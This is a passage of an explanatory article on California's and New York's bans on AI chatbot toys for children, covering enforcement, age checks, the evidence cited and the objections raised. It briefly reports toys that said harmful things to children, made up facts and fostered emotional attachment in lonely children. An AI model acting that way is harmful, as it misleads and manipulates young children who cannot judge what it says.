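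The British government plans to ban romantic companion chatbots for under-18s. New York's wording isn't limited to romance, so it comes closer to McStay's concern about chatbots as confidants.

#### Checking ages

A company that must treat minors differently has to know which users are minors. The Business Council of New York State told legislators in May that the bill defined chatbots too broadly and would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. The fear is that companies will find it cheaper to exclude everyone under 18 than to build a second version. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes both age checks and blanket bans.

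California's AB 1709 requires social media companies to drop features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or keep those users out. It was one of 13 child safety bills that Governor Newsom signed on 10 September. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called it "well-intentioned, but deeply flawed" and warned that it could amount to a full ban for under-16s.

Age checks also work against the data rules, because a company may have to collect documents or face scans from adults to identify children. This objection is serious for general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people of all ages use, but it hardly applies to toys. A company that sells a talking dinosaur for ages 3 and up already knows that children will talk to it, so legislators can regulate toys without requiring age checks.

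### Taking the toys off the shelves

Bans on sale avoid these questions by keeping the product away from children. California passed the first, SB 867. When Hinduja wrote in late August 2026, the bill was waiting in a committee that could have stopped it, but it cleared the legislature within a week. According to Senator Steve Padilla's office, in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, the Assembly passed it 74 to 1. The Senate agreed to the final version 39 to 0, and Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September.

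California's SB 867 bans making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, or offering one to a retailer, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). The law defines a toy as a physical product designed, made or marketed for under-16s to play with. Earlier drafts, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), set the age limit at 18. As an ordinary California statute, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the ban ends on 1 January 2031.

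The law pauses sales of these toys if they are intended for children under 16, including sales to parents. News reports, including *When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026), describe it more narrowly, as a pause on sales to children under 16. Families may keep the toys they have, since the law prohibits possession only with intent to sell or exchange.

New York followed on 24 November, when Governor Hochul signed its moratorium at a toy shop in Harlem (King, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*). Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026) quotes the governor's announcement of the law, S.9408A/A.11144B, which bans the manufacture, distribution and sale of toys with "embedded or integrated AI chatbots" for five years. The announcement gives talking stuffed animals, dolls and robots that use the internet as examples. The law takes effect 90 days after signing, around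 22 February 2027, so shops could still sell the toys over Christmas.

The two states enforce their bans very differently:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the seller to court | A person whom the violation has injured | The state attorney general |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 per day for each violation |
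| One violation lasting 30 days | $1,000, if actual damages are lower | Up to $450,000 |

In California, a family must show an injury before it can sue, and courts may have to decide whether the price of the toy counts as an injury. New York's attorney general can act before any child is harmed. A small importer might risk the California penalty, but a judge there can also order it to stop selling.

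#### Toys the bans may miss

California's ban depends on SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which focuses on meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship. A maker might therefore argue that a quiz robot isn't a companion if it only answers questions, never mentions feelings and forgets the child after each game. If a court agreed, the ban would allow that robot even if it made up facts, but would still prohibit one that remembered a child's birthday. Like the design rules, the law addresses attachment but not factual errors.

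Ordinary smart speakers are exempt as long as they don't sustain a relationship across conversations or produce replies likely to stir a user's emotions. Scripted assistants easily meet these conditions. A generative assistant that remembers last week's conversation might not, but the sales ban would apply only if it also counted as a toy.

The bans also don't cover chatbots on phones and tablets, which many older children already use. So they mostly affect children too young to type, who might otherwise first use a generative chatbot in a toy.

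#### The evidence behind the bans

Hochul justified the ban by citing what toys had told children. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) quotes her as saying that some were "saying harmful things, planting ideas". Her office cited a consumer watchdog's tests of chatbot toys sold for ages 3 to 12. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill, was more concerned about children becoming attached to the toys. His statement in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) compares them to Talky Tina, a doll in a 1963 episode of *The Twilight Zone*, who he says "takes advantage of a lonely child".

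Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored California's bill, told legislators that young children often credit conversational AI with human-like knowledge and authority, and may follow its recommendations even when the recommendations are wrong. It cited a 2017 paper with "initial explorations" in its title. Later experiments on competence trust support only part of Children Now's claim. Even 3- and 4-year-olds can lose trust in a device when they notice its errors, though at home they will miss many of them.

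The American Academy of Pediatrics in California emphasised emotional dependence. It cited a survey in which 33% of young people had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships, and 12% for emotional or mental health support. The survey covered adolescents using chatbots, so it provides little evidence about four-year-olds with toy bears. The Cambridge researchers watched small children with such a toy and asked for safety standards and closer regulation.

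The bans are based on good evidence that unsafe toys reached the market, but very little evidence about how a safe toy would affect a child. Their supporters accept this and treat the bans as a precaution. Padilla wants time to modernise toy safety law, which already protects children from toxic substances and choking.

### Objections to the bans

Hinduja argues that a moratorium on selling AI toys prolongs the lack of knowledge used to justify it. Researchers know very little about how children use the toys, and he expects them to know about as little in 2031 if the toys can't be sold.

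The wording of SB 867 gives him some support. It prohibits making the toys as well as selling them, with no exception for research. A California university that built a talking bear for an experiment could break the law, and if companies stop making the toys, researchers elsewhere will have fewer to study.

But sales didn't produce much research either. The Cambridge team found hardly any earlier studies, although AI toys were already on sale, and it needed just one type of toy for its own. Researchers can still work in the other 48 states and abroad. They can also study many of the open questions without a toy, as the Uppsala team did when it gave children ChatGPT on an iPad. New York's measure includes a task force to study how the toys affect children's development, according to MultiState. A ban does prevent studies lasting several years in ordinary Californian and New York homes, which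 is the kind of evidence the field most lacks.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the bill treats every toy alike, whatever its safeguards, and would deny children technology that might benefit them. This is a fair description, since a maker who passed every audit would still have to stop selling these toys in California, and the ban would not reward improving them before 2031. The technology may also benefit children, though the best evidence is the small preschool study with the storytelling robot. That robot told stories researchers had chosen in advance, and a toy of that kind would probably remain legal.

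Instead of a ban, legislators could require tests and let the toys that pass stay on sale. They would need a standard for this, and the available tests mostly check for harmful content, not for how a toy handles what a child confides in it. Nobody has developed such a standard, so a ban is easier to write and enforce, but it works only while the standard is being developed.

Trade groups had more practical complaints. The Civil Justice Association of California said that the definition of a toy was too vague and would invite lawsuits. Legislators lowered the age limit but added the word "marketed", which may extend the definition to products that weren't designed as toys. The California Retailers Association asked that shops be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy. The final text doesn't contain that condition, so a shop could face a claim even if it didn't know that a toy contained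 a chatbot.

Two state bans also can't stop online sales of AI toys. More than 155 child safety advocates and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling the toys, Bot Mutiny reports, and a large marketplace's decision could affect more families than either law. Congress could set a national rule, but Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* mentions only that a federal bill had been introduced. It also reports that a Maryland bill to regulate the toys had died. The White House favours self-regulation by AI companies.

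California's ban will expire on 1 January 2031 even if no one has written the safety standards by then. If legislators let it expire without those standards, shops could legally sell another toy like Kumma that day.
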